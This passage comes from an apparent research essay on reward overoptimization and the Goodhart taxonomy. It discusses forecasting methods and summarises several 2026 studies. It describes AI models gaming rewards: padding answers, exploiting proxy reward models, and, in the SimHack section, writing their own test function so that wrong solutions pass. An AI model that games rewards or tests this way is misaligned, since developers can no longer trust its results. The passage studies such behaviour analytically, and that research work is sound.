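To forecast the peak, the researcher measures the gold reward at small d. If the reward is 0.90 at n = 10 and 1.18 at n = 100, the best-of-n law gives α = 1 and β = 0.2, with a peak at n of about 1,400. The forecast is sensitive to small errors, since an error of 0.02 in the second measurement would move the peak to about 750 or 3,100. With one chosen answer for each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be roughly 0.03, so the researcher would need more prompts or repeated draws.

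*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, uses a similar early measurement. It calibrates the relation between proxy and true reward on the first tenth of a training run, assuming that the two rise together during that period, then tracks how far they diverge. In the 2022 laws, the loss begins well before the peak, so such a calibration could treat part of that loss as normal.

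Forecasting the peak from early measurements still requires the fitted law, not a category. To test extremal Goodhart, a researcher could train two proxies that correlate equally well with gold reward on ordinary answers, but train one on a much wider range of answers. If extremal Goodhart causes most of β, the proxy trained on the wider range should have a smaller β and a later peak. Equal peaks would count against that explanation. Regressional Goodhart gives no reason to expect a difference.

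Aouad and colleagues advise raising the KL budget with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, which suggests another, still untested forecast of the peak. The unmeasured quantity p in their theory cancels out when one compares two data sets, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 should raise the best budget by log 500, or about 6.2 nats. The gain they prove achievable depends on the square root of M, and using that in place of M would halve the shift to 3.1 nats. If the peak did not move, that would be evidence against the theory, but it would not test the four categories.

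Best-of-n only selects among answers, so none of the 0.19 is causal. For reinforcement learning, the forecast comes from edited answers. Suppose that each extra word is associated with 0.002 more gold reward among ordinary answers, but that adding empty words to an answer doesn't change its gold reward. If the policy then lengthens its answers by 100 words through padding alone, its gold reward should be 0.2 lower than that of best-of-n at the same length.

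For adversarial Goodhart, the researcher has to name in advance the capability at which the curve should break. Wang and Huang conjecture that such a threshold exists but give no value for it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests a way to look for one. In its coding tasks, a judge model scores from 0 to 5 how specifically a model's reasoning describes a way to exploit the gap between proxy and gold reward. The study also probes models directly for this knowledge. Visible hacking appeared only in models where the direct probes gave a measurable signal, and both appeared above a certain model size. A researcher could probe models of several sizes, find the smallest with a clear signal and predict that the law fitted to smaller models will fail at that size.

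General capability would be a poor substitute for such a probe. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, compares how well the agents' programs do on public tests and on held-out ones. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between the two, although even the strongest had one. Part of the trend may reflect programming skill, since a model that programs poorly can fail held-out tests without manipulating anything.

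### Whether the parts would add up

Even accurate forecasts for each category might not sum to the total loss. Suppose noise and the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers together leave the gold reward 0.40 short of the proxy. Removing only the noise cuts the shortfall to 0.25, fixing only the errors cuts it to 0.20, and doing both eliminates it. Removing the noise therefore reduces the shortfall by 0.15 if the errors remain and by 0.20 if they have been fixed, so regressional Goodhart has no single share of the loss.

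The researcher could test every combination of remedies, which takes four conditions for two mechanisms and 16 for four. If the interactions were small, the categories could be separate terms in an equation. Adversarial Goodhart would still be hard to include, because an adversary does its damage through the other three mechanisms and a simple sum would count that damage twice.

Much simpler divisions have the same problem. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues traced 35 percent of the unearned reward in one setting to formatting. Yet the eight features they removed in sequence, including formatting, disclaimers and repeated sentences, together accounted for only 30 percent, partly because the gold reward valued concluding summaries more than the proxy did. They warn that the individual shares overlap and cannot be added up.

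### Predictions from the economics of regulation

In that study, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues did make predictions, and they fixed their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before running each experiment. They logged each later change and what data they had seen when they made it. They treat the policy as a firm, the proxy as its regulator, and proxy reward without a matching gold reward as rent, the economist's term for income that a firm obtains without creating value.

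Two economic theories disagree about regulators who come from the industry they oversee. One holds that the industry captures them, the other that their expertise makes them harder to fool. Wang and colleagues modeled this with policies and proxies built on the same pretrained model family. They measured a capture index, the share of the proxy gain that is not reflected in the gold reward. The capture theory predicts a higher index when policy and proxy share a family, and the expertise theory predicts a lower one.

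The experiment used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and averaged two larger reward models to obtain the gold reward. Even before optimization, proxies gave answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations of extra rent. But optimization did not exploit same-family proxies more effectively. At 4 nats under reinforcement learning, the capture index for same-family pairs differed from that for other pairs by only 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.101, which is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. A shared family shifted the starting level but did not detectably change the slope, so neither theory's prediction came true.

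A prediction about audits did better. It gave only a direction, but the data could have contradicted it. Wang and colleagues occasionally replaced the proxy reward with gold reward during training and fined the policy for excess rent. They kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. They had decided that a clearly positive slope would favor frequent audits, while an interval within 0.03 of zero would fit the theory that only the expected fine matters. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the policy's win rate over its starting version by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.5.

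The study measured its best-known figure rather than forecasting it. By the end of reinforcement learning, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no corresponding gain in gold reward. Gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

Their data also make it possible to check, in hindsight, the forecast that a correlation should give. The proxies for the reinforcement-learning runs correlated with the gold reward at 0.713 and 0.708. All scores were in standard deviations, so the simple regressional model predicts that about 0.71 of the proxy gain will be real, for a capture index of 0.29.

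| Policy and proxy | Forecast | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | End of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.29 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The forecast is quite good for best-of-n. The four values average 0.31, and the gold reward did not start to fall at any n up to 256, which is what the normal model implies. This is encouraging for the regressional part of the design, but nobody made the forecast in advance, and the published correlations may include differences between prompts, which best-of-n cannot exploit. The formula fails for reinforcement learning, where the index varies widely at 4 nats and then climbs.

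Wang and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant once, in their survey of related work, and take their hypotheses from economics. The economic theories predicted opposite signs for the same measurable quantity, which the four categories did not. Their gold reward was synthetic, although two independent judge models agreed with it on about 86 percent of calibration pairs. They did not repeat the training experiments on larger models.

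### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Another study from the same month, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), forecast the step at which reward hacking takes over a reinforcement-learning run. It defined this as the first step at which at least half of the model's outputs are hacks. In the main task, a model had to solve programming problems. The prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show the function, so the model could write its own version that would accept almost anything.

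For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model's output will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws outputs from these probabilities and adjusts them according to which outputs earned more reward than others for the same problem. Part of each adjustment carries over to other problems, because a model that learns a trick on one may use it on another. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these effects from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

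They then forecast eight unseen training recipes for a model with 4 billion parameters. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. The forecast of the median takeover step was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual medians was 0.85. Forecasts based on five real runs of each recipe were less accurate when compared with five other runs of the same recipe, with an average error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator probably did better because takeover varies by chance between runs, and it could average over 100 simulated runs per recipe.

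Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the halfway mark. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the takeover in such cases. Without that recipe, the simulator still had the lower average error, at 12.9 percent compared with 26.9 percent. Its advantage was much smaller at the early end of the distribution, where the average losses were 7.9 and 8.3 percent. The early end matters to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over in most runs.

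These recipes were a held-out test, but Deng and colleagues also tested forecasts made before training. They chose four orderings of the training problems using only the simulator's forecasts, then trained on them. Hacking took over 96.6 percent later on average than under four ordinary orderings. They also found that a model's initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking would take over. A measurement before optimization, like the correlation in the worked design, may therefore need to be combined with a model of how training changes behavior.

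SimHack also depends on a taxonomy, but researchers can count the outputs in each category. Tests that a computer can run give every output exactly one of three labels, so the three shares always sum to one. Some of the choices are debatable, such as counting a working solution as a hack if the model also wrote a test function that approves wrong answers, but anyone who applies the rule will get the same count. The four Goodhart categories describe why a proxy fails, which a single output usually does not reveal. An overlong answer may reflect noise in the proxy, unfamiliar conditions, padding, or all three.

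Instances of hacking are easier to count when the researchers planted the loophole themselves. Deng and colleagues used only two loopholes, and the eight-recipe test involved only one. All the recipes drew on the same pool of problems. The simulator also needed the larger model's starting rates of hacking, which took 1,024 outputs per problem to estimate. The simulator could not have forecast an exploit that nobody knew how to detect, and it does not explain why a reward is open to exploitation, which is the question the Goodhart categories address.

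### The case for a taxonomy that does not predict

A taxonomy can be useful without yielding forecasts, and Manheim and Garrabrant did not promise any. It can, for example, help people choose a remedy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of unexpected behavior in AI systems, divides reward hacking into flaws in the reward and gaps in the learning environment. The remedy is generally to revise the reward in the first case and usually to fix a bug or add a missing constraint in the second. The survey describes the boundary as fuzzy, but an engineer can still use the division to decide where to start looking.

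The Goodhart categories can serve the same purpose. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, may also work for regressional Goodhart. Bayesian reasoning would not help much in extremal cases, where it is safer to stay close to typical outputs. Belenky and colleagues also defend the taxonomy by arguing that each category implies a different mitigation, but they do not match mitigations to categories.

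A claim about remedies is a prediction about direction, if not size. If the categories call for different remedies, a remedy for one should work less well on another, and a researcher can check this by applying both remedies to the same failure. For example, retraining on unfamiliar answers should delay a peak caused by extremal Goodhart, while averaging out random errors should barely move it. This version of the defense therefore still requires a way to tell the categories apart before applying a remedy.

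Other uses of the categories require no prediction. A list of four mechanisms can help a newcomer understand how proxies fail or give a designer a checklist, and nothing in the 2022 results counts against those uses. But Gao and colleagues made a stronger claim when they interpreted a difference in slopes as an amount of regressional Goodhart. An amount has to be measurable, and the list's usefulness as a checklist is not evidence that the difference in slopes measures it.
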